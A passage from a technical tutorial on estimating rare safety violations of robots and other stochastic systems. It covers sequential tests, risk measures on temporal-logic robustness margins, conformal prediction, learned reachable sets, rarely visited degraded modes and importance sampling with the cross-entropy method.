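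Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the violation probability is above or below a limit. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows the tester to check the result after every run. The tester chooses an acceptable probability p₀ and a higher, unacceptable one p₁. Between them is an *indifference region*, where either verdict would do. After N runs with k violations, the test compares how likely the results are under the two probabilities:

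Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(N − k)

The tester rejects the robot if Λ reaches 20, accepts it if Λ falls to 1/20, and otherwise simulates another run.

These limits keep the chance of each kind of error at or below 5 per cent. Every sequence of runs that ends in rejection is at least 20 times as likely under p₁ as under p₀. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 under p₁, so it is at most 1/20 under p₀. The same argument with p₀ and p₁ exchanged bounds the probability of wrong acceptance.

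For the hall, let p₀ be 5 in 100,000 and p₁ be 10 in 100,000. A violation doubles Λ, while a run without one lowers it by 0.005 per cent. With no violations, the robot passes after about 59,900 runs, and each violation adds about 13,900 more. At the robot's true violation probability, the test takes about 85,000 runs on average, compared with 4.8 million for an estimate with 10 per cent relative error. However, the test gives only a pass or fail result, and it takes longer if the true probability is in or near the indifference region.

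David, Larsen and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, report a similar reduction in runs with the tool UPPAAL-SMC. In their example, two rooms share a heater that switches on and off at random. They needed 738 runs to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the probability that one room stays warm enough. Testing whether this probability was at least 0.69 took 902 runs. They calculate that an estimate of comparable precision, to within half a percentage point, would have taken 73,778 runs. Both run counts for estimation match the Hoeffding formula with δ = 0.05.

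### The distribution of the margin

Counting violations uses only the sign of each run's robustness margin. In *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013) treat the margin as a random variable R and study its whole distribution. They summarise it by the average margin, the average among runs that satisfy the formula, and the average among runs that violate it. If a margin of exactly zero has no probability, these are related by

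E[R] = (1 − p) E[R | R > 0] + p E[R | R < 0]

One example is a chemical system that settles at either a high or a low number of molecules. The formula requires the number to reach 300 within 10 time units and then stay at or above 300 for 15 time units. About 46 per cent of runs satisfied it. A system that hovered around 300 could have the same probability of satisfying the formula, but its margins would all be close to zero. In this system, the average margin was 170 in satisfying runs and −240 in violating ones. These separate averages reveal two distinct kinds of behaviour that the overall average of −53 does not show.

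When violations are rare, the overall average is even less informative about them. If the violating runs in the hall had an average margin of −0.4 metres instead of −0.1, the overall average would fall by p × 0.3 metres, or about 0.006 millimetres.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Risk measures from finance focus on the worst runs. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) applied them to the robustness margin. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) extended the approach in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*. They define the cost of a run as its margin with the sign reversed, so a lower cost is better.

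The *value at risk* at level β is the smallest cost that a run stays at or below with probability at least β. If it is −0.2 metres at level 0.95, then at least 95 per cent of runs have a margin of 0.2 metres or more. The *conditional value at risk* is the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − β of runs, provided the costs have a continuous distribution. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* that value at risk does not measure how severe the outcomes beyond its threshold are.

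In the hall, the worst 1 in 10,000 runs, which correspond to level 0.9999, include all the violations, and about a fifth of these runs are violations. The value at risk is the margin at which this group begins, so it is still positive. If the violations become more severe, only the conditional value at risk changes.

Lindemann and colleagues compared six routes for a delivery robot that must visit two areas and avoid two others whose positions are uncertain. They simulated each route 15,000 times. The table converts their cost bounds for three of the routes back into margins, each a lower bound with 99 per cent confidence.

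| Route | Margin reached by 90% of runs | Margin reached by 97.5% of runs | Average margin of the worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | −0.086 | −0.301 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.086 | −0.130 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.042 |

Routes 4 and 6 look equally good at the 90 per cent level, and their average margins are nearly the same. Route 6 is safer only further into the tail. Its figure in the last column is low almost entirely because of statistical uncertainty. The sample average was about 0.249, and the bound subtracts about 0.207 from it.

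The team also tested neural networks that steer a car through a double left turn in the driving simulator CARLA, running each network 1,000 times. The car had to stay within 2.25 metres of its planned path. A network that imitated an expert controller did so in 97.5 per cent of runs, and one that used a learned barrier function did so in 86.3 per cent. The second network's average margin appeared better, but the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, so that advantage is uncertain. The imitating network had the better value at risk at level 0.85, and the confidence intervals for that measure do not overlap.

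The barrier-based network's violations all came early in the run. When the requirement applied only after the first 10 seconds, this network met it in all 1,000 runs, with a margin of at least 0.794 metres in 95 per cent of runs. A single risk figure for the whole turn would not have shown when the violations occurred.

### What a sample without violations can establish

The tester can estimate some of these quantities from safe runs alone, most easily the average margin. If the tester limits all margins to between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, Hoeffding's inequality gives the average from 10,000 runs to within 1.4 centimetres at 95 per cent confidence. Capping high margins can only lower the average, so the lower bound also holds for the original margins.

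Estimating a quantile of the margin requires enough runs to reach the relevant part of the tail, but none of them has to include a violation. The zero-failure bound also works if "violation" is replaced by "margin below the smallest one seen". With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3/N of all runs have a margin below the smallest in a sample of N. For 30,000 runs, this means that at least about 99.99 per cent of all runs have a margin at least as large as the smallest one seen.

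The value-at-risk bound used by Lindemann and colleagues requires far more data at such levels. It allows for an error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) in the estimated share of runs, and it is infinite when this error exceeds 1 − β. With δ = 0.05, a finite bound requires 738 runs at β = 0.95 but 184 million at β = 0.9999.

The conditional value at risk is harder because it depends on the size of margins that the sample may not contain. Lindemann and colleagues assume that every margin lies between known limits a and b, and add this allowance to the cost estimated from the sample:

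√(5 ln(3/δ)/(N(1 − β))) × (b − a)

For the hall, with margins limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 metres and δ = 0.05, reducing the allowance to 5 centimetres at level 0.9999 takes about 82 million runs. Without limits on the margin, or some other assumption about the tail, a finite sample gives no upper bound on this average, since one extremely unlikely run could change it by any amount.

A sample without violations gives no estimate of the average margin *given* a violation. One could extrapolate from the margins of safe runs to values below zero, but this assumes that violations arise in the same way as near misses. That assumption mostly fails in the hall, because most violations come from the degraded mode, while most near misses in a sample of ordinary size come from the normal mode.

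### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a lower bound on the margin of the next run without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the method in terms of costs, which becomes the following for margins:

1. Record the margins of K independent *calibration* runs and sort them from smallest to largest.
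2. Choose a permitted failure probability δ and compute m = (K + 1)δ, rounded down to a whole number.
3. Use the m-th smallest margin as the bound.

A new run from the same distribution will have a margin at or above this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. By symmetry, if all K + 1 runs are independent draws from one distribution, the new run is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is the fifth smallest calibration margin. The new run falls below it only if its margin is among the lowest five of 100, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

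If (K + 1)δ is less than 1, then m is zero and the only valid bound is minus infinity, so the smallest δ that gives a finite bound is 1/(K + 1). With 10,000 calibration runs in the hall, this δ is nearly five times the violation probability. Reducing it to the violation probability takes about 47,600 runs, and there is then a 63 per cent chance that the smallest margin among those runs is negative.

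The probability 1 − δ is an average over all possible calibration sets. The tester draws only one, and new runs may fall below its bound with probability greater than δ. For continuous margins, Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the share of new runs that meet the bound. When the bound is the smallest of K margins, the chance that more than a share ε of new runs fall below it is (1 − ε)^K. Setting this to 5 per cent gives ε ≈ 3/K, which matches the zero-failure bound. With 10,000 margins, a new run falls below the smallest with a probability of at most 1 in 10,001, averaged over calibration sets. For the set actually drawn, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most 3 in 10,000 new runs fall below it.

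Conformal prediction can also be applied to errors other than margins. Lindemann and colleagues considered a robot that had to pass within 0.6 units of two locations measured by noisy sensors. They recorded the larger of the two sensor errors in each calibration sample and calculated a bound C such that a new error should be at most C with probability 0.95. They then planned a path to pass within 0.6 − C of the measured locations. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each sample size, and the new error was at most C in 96.3 per cent of repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7 per cent with 500 and 95.7 per cent with 1,000.

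The same idea can predict the outcome of a run still in progress. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict the rest of a trajectory from its beginning. For each calibration run, they subtracted the true margin from the predicted one. These differences gave a bound C on how much a prediction is likely to overestimate the margin. If the predicted margin of a new run exceeds C, the method classifies the run as safe.

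They tested this on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds, with 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The prediction was too optimistic by at most C in 96 of 100 test runs. In CARLA, with 200 calibration runs, this bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each of two steering controllers. For one controller, the method wrongly classified one of the 100 test runs as safe.

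An indirect version bounds the error of the predicted state at every future step, then calculates the worst margin within those bounds. It shows which part of the formula might be violated, but it has to divide δ among the steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, so a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The margins for the aircraft were also lower than those from the direct method.

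### Reachable sets learned from runs

A bound on the margin applies to only one formula. If the requirement changes, the tester has to recompute the margins and may need new runs. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) first learns where the system can go, then evaluates formulas. "PAC" stands for *probably approximately correct*, which means that, with confidence 1 − β over the choice of sample, at least a share 1 − ε of new runs behave as stated.

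The method works as follows:

1. Simulate a set of training runs and fit an ellipsoid around their states at each time step. Together, the ellipsoids form a tube.
2. Simulate a fresh set of test runs and count how many leave the tube at any step. From this count, calculate an ε such that, with confidence 1 − β, at least 1 − ε of all runs stay inside the whole tube.
3. For each predicate and time step, find the smallest and largest margins anywhere in the ellipsoid.
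4. Combine these intervals with the minima and maxima that define the margin of the formula.

Any run that stays inside the tube has a margin within the final interval, so the interval contains the margins of at least 1 − ε of runs, with the same confidence. If the whole interval is positive, at least that share of runs satisfies the formula. If it contains both positive and negative values, the result is undefined.

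The guarantee has to cover the tube as a whole. In *Risk Mitigation for Interval Signal Temporal Logic Monitoring and Synthesis*, Baird, Schoer and colleagues (2025) find that the alternative, multiplying separate probabilities for each time step, is generally too conservative to be useful. In the hall, if each of 600 readings stayed within its bounds with probability 0.999, the product would be only 0.55.

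Krasowski and colleagues tested pacSTL on a simulated quadrotor drone over 5 seconds. The drone had to stay below 1.5 metres, climb to at least 0.85 metres within the first second and remain there, and never move and rotate fast at the same time. They used 1,500 training runs, 1,500 test runs and β = 10⁻⁹, and compared the result with a direct estimate of the margin interval from the same number of runs.

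| | pacSTL | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin interval | 0.035 to 0.131 | 0.063 to 0.120 |
| ε | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Computing time | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

Both intervals are positive, so both methods verified the requirement for most runs. The direct estimate is more precise, and pacSTL is faster only once the tube exists. Simulating the runs took 6.1 of the 6.6 seconds for the direct estimate, and pacSTL also has to do this once. pacSTL saves time when the requirement changes, for example to a different minimum height, because it can reuse the tube.

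The pacSTL interval was conservative. In 150,000 further runs, every margin fell inside it, although ε would have allowed more than 13,000 to fall outside. Krasowski and colleagues tried to lower ε by considering only the two time steps that determine the ends of the interval, which meant assuming that the true extremes occur at the same steps. For the drone, ε instead rose to 0.138, because the method adds the failure probabilities of the two steps.

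Reusing the tube is particularly helpful during operation. In a second experiment, a ship monitored another vessel approaching head-on. The program shifted and rotated a stored tube to match the other vessel's position and heading, and each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average. Here a positive margin meant the ship had to take evasive action. A cautious policy could turn the ship as soon as the upper end of the interval became positive, while a less cautious one could wait until the whole interval was positive.

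An ε of 0.091 is far too large for the robot in the hall, and the number of test runs limits how small ε can get. Even if none of the 1,500 test runs had left the tube, ε would have been about 0.014 at this level of confidence. Reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 2.1 million test runs, all inside the tube. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of runs stays the same in operation. In the hall, a set of 1,500 training runs has an 86 per cent chance of containing no degraded run, and the tube would then be fitted to the normal mode alone.

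## Why rarely visited modes mislead the estimates

In a system with modes, the violation probability is a sum with one term for each mode:

p = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + …

Here πₘ is the probability that a run visits mode m, and pₘ is the probability of a violation given that visit. Each run must count towards exactly one mode. If localisation can fail partway through a crossing, for example, the analyst can count every run that loses it as degraded. In the simplest model of the hall, each run keeps the mode it starts in:

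| Mode | Visit probability | Violation probability given the visit | Product | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5% |
| Degraded | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 95% |

The two factors can come from different studies. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018) simulates an airliner that descends between two mountain peaks with a faulty altitude reading. The pilot notices the fault after 30 seconds on average and then climbs. Every run starts with the fault, so the model gives the probability of hitting the ground once the fault is present. Calculating the accident rate also requires the probability of the fault itself, which the paper leaves to other work.

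A sample of 10,000 ordinary crossings contains one degraded run on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance (0.9999^10,000) that it contains none. If it contains at least one, there is still a 71 per cent chance that no degraded run violates the requirement. A tester who has only normal runs is measuring a violation probability of 1 in a million, when the robot's overall probability is 21 in a million. The relative error grows as the normal mode gets safer. If normal runs violated the requirement once in a billion crossings, missing the degraded mode would make the estimate about 20,000 times too low.

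Plain Monte Carlo is still correct on average over many samples, but no single sample of 10,000 runs can give an estimate close to the true failure probability. Most such samples give an estimate of zero, and the rest give at least 1 in 10,000, nearly five times the true value.

### Means and variances

Suppose the average robustness margin is 1.2 metres in normal runs and 0.3 metres in degraded ones. The overall average is

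0.9999 × 1.2 + 0.0001 × 0.3 = 1.19991 metres

so the degraded mode lowers it by 0.09 millimetres. If the normal margins roughly follow a bell curve, a violation probability of 1 in a million implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 metres. The average of 10,000 margins then has a standard error of 2.5 millimetres, nearly 30 times the effect of the degraded mode. It takes about 7.7 million runs to bring the standard error down to 0.09 millimetres. That many runs would include about 770 degraded ones, so anyone who sorted the runs by mode would have noticed the problem much sooner.

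The variance doesn't help either, since the degraded runs raise the overall standard deviation by less than half a millimetre. A single bell curve fitted to all the margins, even with the exact mean and variance, would give a probability of about 1 in a million for a negative margin, because the curve describes the normal runs and most violations come from the degraded ones.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong software. Suppose an update adds 1 centimetre to the average margin in normal runs but doubles the violation probability in degraded runs to 0.4. The overall average margin improves by almost exactly 1 centimetre, but the overall violation probability rises from 2.1 to 4.1 in 100,000. A developer who simulates 10,000 crossings with the new version still has a 66 per cent chance of seeing no violations.

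Training a controller on ordinary runs has a similar problem, which Liu and Feng (2022) call the *curse of rarity* in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Training adjusts a neural network in the direction of an estimated gradient, and most runs carry little information about rare dangers. Suppose only a share ρ of the runs affects the gradient on average, while the rest just add noise. Liu and Feng prove that setting the contributions of the rest to zero reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ, if the typical size of a run's contribution is the same in both groups. If ρ is 1 in 10,000, the variance falls by a factor of at least 10,000. Deciding which runs to keep is difficult. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well.

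### Intervals around zero

When 10,000 runs produce no violations, the textbook interval has zero width, but the exact binomial upper bound on the violation rate is 3 in 10,000. Rarely visited modes help explain why that bound has to be so high. If 3 in every 10,000 runs entered an unknown mode and all of those runs violated the requirement, a sample of 10,000 runs would still miss the mode 5 per cent of the time.

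A count of zero also leaves open whether a mode is rare or impossible to reach. In *SReach*, Wang, Zuliani and colleagues (2014) analyzed a model of a virus engineered to kill bacteria under light. Their tool estimated a probability close to zero for every path through one mode. To find out whether they had merely missed a rare event, they raised the probability of entering that mode and ran the analysis again. The estimates stayed near zero, and they concluded that the model could never enter the mode. This check helps distinguish an unlikely switch from a mode that something else makes unreachable, although another sample without a visit doesn't prove that the mode is unreachable.

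### Coverage that holds only on average

The conformal guarantee holds on average over modes as well as over calibration sets. If δ is 0.05, one run in 20 may fall below the bound, and the guarantee does not restrict which ones. Only one run in 10,000 is degraded, so every degraded run could fall below the bound and still make up just 1/500 of the runs allowed to do so.

The hall example comes close to this. With many calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the bound settles near 0.79 metres, the margin that 95 per cent of all runs exceed. If margins in the degraded runs also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0.3 metres and a fifth of them negative, about nine in ten degraded runs fall below the bound.

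Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25, provided the predictions were right often enough for older patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise warns that conformal prediction intervals can cover too few cases in one group and too many in another.

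A stricter overall level can protect the small groups. If a group has probability q and the bound fails in more than a share α of its runs, that group alone contributes more than αq to the overall failure probability. Setting δ = αq rules this out. For the degraded mode with α = 0.05, δ must be 5 in a million, which requires at least 199,999 calibration runs. With exactly that many, the bound is the smallest margin among them, and the same bound applies to the normal runs. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it must protect *every* group of at least a given probability without assumptions about the distribution.

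A tester who knows the modes in advance can calibrate each one separately. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) does this for programs that classify signals, setting a separate threshold for each class. In the hall, 19 calibration runs in the degraded mode are enough for a finite bound with δ = 0.05. Collecting them by ordinary simulation takes about 190,000 crossings, so separate calibration saves hardly any runs, but it keeps the normal mode's bound at 0.79 metres.

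Modes can be calibrated separately because each has a positive probability. A useful guarantee for every exact value of a continuous quantity, such as the quality of the laser match, is not achievable. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), a method that gave such a guarantee for all distributions could only produce trivial prediction sets.

In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) tested calibrating each mode separately on several simulated systems, aiming for 90 per cent coverage in each mode. Their modes are types of path, such as turning left or right, rather than conditions of the equipment. A generative model predicts possible trajectories from the current state, a classifier sorts them by mode, and the program calculates an interval of margins for each mode.

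The benefit of using separate intervals depended on how much data each mode had. For a signal with three equally common modes, a single interval had an average width of 23.2, while the separate intervals had a combined width of 10.8. In another test, an agent had to avoid the walls and obstacles in a room, and it rarely took two of its four types of path. The single interval had a width of 1.09 and covered 93.5 per cent of all margins. The separate intervals had an infinite average width because the rare modes had too little data in some starting states.

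With the correct mode labels, coverage in the two rare modes was 86.2 and 88.0 per cent, slightly below the target, although Cairoli and colleagues write that every mode met it. They don't report the single interval's coverage for each mode, so its performance in the rare ones is unknown. Unlike an interval of width 1.09, an infinite interval shows the operator that data are lacking, though it is no use for planning a route.

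### A gradual approach or a sudden switch

Goswami and Le Gland (2014), in *Marginalization for rare event simulation in switching diffusions*, describe a general pattern that fits the hall. A system usually has a nominal mode, in which it is unlikely to reach the critical region, and degraded modes, which it seldom enters but in which reaching that region is "very easy". Goswami and Le Gland want a simulation to reveal both types of dangerous trajectory as well as the total probability, and they note that sampling modes with very small probabilities can be tricky. Their method avoids sampling the modes.

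In the normal mode, a violation is rare because many small deviations have to add up. For example, a run might pass through six stages, each closer to an obstacle, with a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the first stage and of moving from each stage to the next. The sixth stage is a violation, so its probability is 1 in a million. Among 10,000 runs, about 1,000 reach the first stage, 100 the second, 10 the third and one the fourth. None violates the requirement, but the tester can see how runs approach failure and roughly how quickly their number falls.

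Collisions in the degraded mode are rare almost entirely because localisation rarely fails. Normal runs contain no earlier stages of a localisation failure, however closely the tester examines them.

Distance to the nearest obstacle is therefore a good warning sign for a gradual approach but a poor one for a switch between modes. The ideal warning sign would be the *committor function*, the probability that a run will end in a violation given its current state. Within the normal mode, this probability tends to rise as the robot gets closer to an obstacle, but when localisation fails, it jumps although the robot has not moved. In the earlier model where localisation can fail during the crossing, the violation probability with 60 seconds left is 0.0000071 in the normal mode and 0.199 in the degraded mode, about 28,000 times as high.

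After the switch, the true distance becomes informative again because the growing position error can gradually move the robot towards an obstacle. But the switch is the unlikely event, and it has already happened by then.

Industrial plants have the same structure. In *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis*, Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues (2022) model a pool of water that cools spent nuclear fuel. The system fails if the water boils away to a critical level. This cannot happen while every component works, but it eventually will if the main power supply and all three emergency generators break down and stay broken. Chennetier and colleagues therefore approximate the committor function from the components' status, without using the temperature or the water level.

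In *Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes*, Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2019) measured how a sudden switch affects a form of multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies the runs that seem closest to failure. One of their examples is a dam with two valves. Each valve gets stuck about once every 1,000 time units, and a repair takes 10 units on average. The water stays at level 0 until both valves are stuck. It then rises by 1 per time unit, and the dam fails if the level exceeds 10 within 50 time units. The failure probability is about 1.1 in 10,000.

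With 100,000 runs per estimate, splitting had nearly 30 times the variance of plain Monte Carlo. Chraibi and colleagues had not tuned the score that selects runs for copying, which may explain part of this. In a second example, a room with two heaters, they did tune it, and the variance was still almost four times that of plain Monte Carlo. Both scores took the number of working components into account, so replacing distance with a better score may not be enough. They attribute the poor results to breakdowns and repairs being so infrequent that most copies of a run follow exactly the same path and add no new information.

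### When a rare mode can be ignored

One could argue that a mode that occurs once in 10,000 runs is too rare to matter. Barber and colleagues accept a version of this argument in their medical example, where they say it may be tolerable for some rare groups of patients to receive inaccurate predictions.

For a single robot, the argument is sometimes sound. Mode m adds πₘpₘ to the violation probability, and this is at most πₘ because pₘ cannot exceed 1. If the operator tolerates one violation in 1,000 crossings, the degraded mode can account for at most a tenth of that limit, even if every degraded run ends in a violation, so it needs no further study. But if the limit is 1 in 100,000, leaving the mode out makes the robot appear to pass, with 0.1 violations per 100,000 crossings when the true figure is 2.1.

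The argument also requires evidence that the mode is rare. If 10,000 sampled runs never visit the mode, we can conclude only that the probability of a visit is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

The severity of violations matters as well. Suppose a third mode occurs once in 10 million crossings and always leads to a violation. It adds less than half a per cent to the violation probability, but if each of its violations does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, it accounts for more than 80 per cent of the expected harm. The operator should therefore compare the tolerance with the visit probability multiplied by the expected harm per visit.

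A limit that seems reasonable for one robot may be far too loose for a large fleet. If 1,000 robots each make 500 crossings a day, about 50 crossings across the fleet are degraded each day, and 10 of those violate the requirement. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak note that the target in aviation is often at most one accident in a billion units of time. A fault that occurs once in 100 million units would exceed that limit if a fifth of such faults caused an accident.

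These calculations give averages, but a shared cause can concentrate the violations on a few days. Suppose that, with probability 1 in 10,000 per day, someone rearranges the shelves and every robot loses localisation for the day. Each crossing has the same violation probability as before, but the fleet now has no violations from degraded localisation on most days and 100,000 on a bad day, instead of about 10 a day.

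Shared causes also make test data less informative than they seem. A log of a million independent crossings would contain about 100 degraded ones. If the fleet recorded the log over 1,000 days and all crossings on a given day shared the same mode, the chance that it contained any would be only about 10 per cent. The binomial bound would also be invalid, because it assumes independent runs.

Backup equipment can also fail from the same cause as the equipment it backs up. If two sensors each fail independently in 1 run in 10,000, both fail together in 1 run in 100 million. If 1 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as ice, both fail together in about 1 run in a million, roughly 100 times as often. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak mention icing as one reason aircraft altitude systems can fail despite their backups.

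The argument fails if someone can trigger the mode on purpose. A person who knows that blocking the laser degrades localisation can choose when it happens, so the mode's frequency in past operation is no longer relevant. The violation probability is 0.2 for a crossing in which the attack succeeds. If an attacker succeeded in one crossing in 100, the overall violation probability would rise to about 0.002, almost 100 times its usual value.

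## Importance sampling

In a simulator, a tester can put the robot into its degraded mode as often as needed. *Importance sampling* draws runs from a distribution that makes violations common, then weights each run to correct for the change. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) traces the idea to the Manhattan Project in the 1940s. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but if the distribution is badly chosen, it can look precise and still be far off.

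### Weighting each run

Suppose the tester draws disturbances from a density q(x) instead of the original p(x). The *weight* of a run, also called its likelihood ratio, is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If a disturbance is 100 times as likely under q as in operation, its weight is 0.01. Let I(x) be 1 if the run violates the requirement and 0 if it does not. The estimate from N runs is the average of the weighted results:

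p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

Its expected value is the violation probability p, because q cancels:

∫ w(x) I(x) q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = p

This works only if q gives some probability to every violation that can happen under p(x), because the estimate leaves out any violation that q excludes.

The variance of one weighted result is the average of w²I under q, minus p². One factor of w turns q back into p(x), so the average of w²I under q equals the average of wI under p(x). That is p × W, where W is the average weight of the violations that happen in ordinary operation. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

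√((W/p − 1)/N)

Plain Monte Carlo gives every run a weight of 1, so W = 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A smaller W gives a smaller error, but W can exceed 1. Reijsbergen warns in a thesis on rare-event simulation that an unsuitable distribution can make the variance infinite. This happens, for example, if large sensor errors cause violations and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the tester draws them from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7.

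The error is zero if every violation has the weight p. The density that achieves this is

q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/p

which is the original distribution restricted to violations. Every run then violates the requirement, and a single run gives the exact answer. But nobody can use this distribution directly, because its formula contains p, the unknown probability.

In the model where localisation can fail during the crossing, the ideal distribution multiplies the probability of each transition by the violation probability after the transition, divided by the violation probability before it. With 60 seconds left, the violation probability is 0.0000071 in the normal mode and would be about 0.196 after a switch to the degraded mode. The ideal distribution raises the probability of a switch in the first second from 1 in a million to about 1 in 36. It assigns zero probability to a switch in the last second,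 because the robot would then have no time left to hit anything. Calculating these factors requires the violation probability from every state, and an analyst who knew those probabilities would not need to sample.

### Raising the degraded mode to one half

In the simpler model, each run keeps the mode it starts in. Suppose the tester raises the probability of the degraded mode from 1 in 10,000 to one half, leaves everything else unchanged and simulates 10,000 runs.

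| | Normal | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| New probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a run | 1.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Expected runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected violations | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| Amount one violation adds to the estimate | 20 in 100,000 | 0.002 in 100,000 |

In 99.5 per cent of such samples, every violation occurs in the degraded mode. The estimate is then about 2.0 in 100,000, and the relative error calculated from the sample is 3 per cent. In the other 0.5 per cent, at least one normal run violates the requirement. A normal violation has 10,000 times the weight of a degraded one, so the estimate jumps to about 22 in 100,000. The estimates average to the correct 2.1 in 100,000, but the true relative error is about 67 per cent, which is still better than the 218 per cent of plain Monte Carlo.

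In the formula for the relative error, the 67 per cent comes almost entirely from violations in the normal mode. These make up 5 per cent of violations in operation, and each has a weight of 2. They account for nearly all of W, which is about 0.095, while violations in the degraded mode contribute only 0.0002. Jégourel and colleagues therefore require a sampling distribution to make violations frequent and to keep their relative frequencies close to those in the original distribution. The distribution used here meets the first condition, since one run in ten violates the requirement, but not the second, since only about one violation in 200,000 is in the normal mode.

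The usual estimate is only 5 per cent too low, because the normal mode happens to contribute little to the probability of a violation. A tester could not tell from the sample that this contribution is small. If normal runs violated the requirement 20 times as often, the true probability would be 4.0 in 100,000, but about 90 per cent of samples would still give an estimate of 2.0 in 100,000 and an apparent relative error of 3 per cent.

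The sample variance is therefore not enough, and the tester should also look at the weights of the *safe* runs. In this sample, thousands of safe runs have a weight of 2, and if just one of them had been a violation, the estimate would be 11 times as large. Another common check is whether all the weights average about 1, as they should. This sample passes that check, so it would not reveal the problem.

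To reduce the true error, the tester also has to make violations more common *within* the normal mode, for example by increasing the sensor noise. Suppose this raised the share of normal runs with a violation to one in ten, and each of those violations had a weight of about 0.00002. The sample would then contain about 500 normal violations, and the true relative error would fall to about 3 per cent.

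### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* searches for a good sampling distribution within a chosen family, such as bell curves with different means. It measures how far a member q_θ is from the ideal distribution q* as the average of ln(q*(x)/q_θ(x)) under q*. Minimising this distance makes violations as likely as possible under q_θ, with each violation counted in proportion to its weight. The unknown p affects only the scale, so the search doesn't need it.

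If violations are too rare to appear at the start, the method approaches them in stages:

1. Start with the original distribution and simulate a batch of runs.
2. Find the margin that separates the lowest 10 per cent of runs from the rest. If it is below zero, use zero.
3. Select the runs with margins at or below this level and calculate their weights.
4. Choose the θ that maximises the sum of w(xᵢ) ln q_θ(xᵢ) over these runs.
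5. Repeat with the new distribution until the level reaches zero. Then draw a fresh sample and calculate the weighted estimate.

For a bell curve with a fixed width, step 4 sets the new mean to the weighted average of the selected values. Suppose a normal run violates the requirement when a single error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in a million. With large batches, the search goes like this:

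| Round | Mean of the sampling distribution | Level | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.95 |

About 58 per cent of draws from the final distribution cause a violation. It takes about 540 runs to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10 per cent, compared with nearly 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

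The method can go wrong when it adjusts the mode probabilities. Step 4 sets the new probability of the degraded mode to that mode's weighted share of the violations. In a typical sample from the hall, all the violations occur in the degraded mode, so the method gives the normal mode a probability of zero and never samples it again. The apparent relative error falls from 3 to 2 per cent, and the estimate stays at 2.0 in 100,000 however many runs follow.

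Knowing the degraded mode's true share of the violations, 95 per cent, would not help a tester who adjusted only the mode probabilities. If the tester made that share the mode's new probability, a normal run would have a weight of 21, W would be exactly 1, and the true relative error would be the same as for plain Monte Carlo. The distribution closest to the ideal one by this measure does not always have the smallest variance.

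### Temporal logic and hybrid systems

Jégourel and colleagues applied the method to temporal-logic properties. Their models consist of *commands*, such as "a working component fails" or "a broken component is repaired", each with a rate that may depend on the state. The algorithm gives each command one factor that multiplies its rate in every state, so the number of factors does not grow with the number of states. It counts how often each command occurred in the runs that satisfy the formula, divides that count by the number expected under the current rates, and multiplies the command's factor by the result. For example, if repairs occurred 20 times when 40 were expected, the algorithm halves the factor for repairs.

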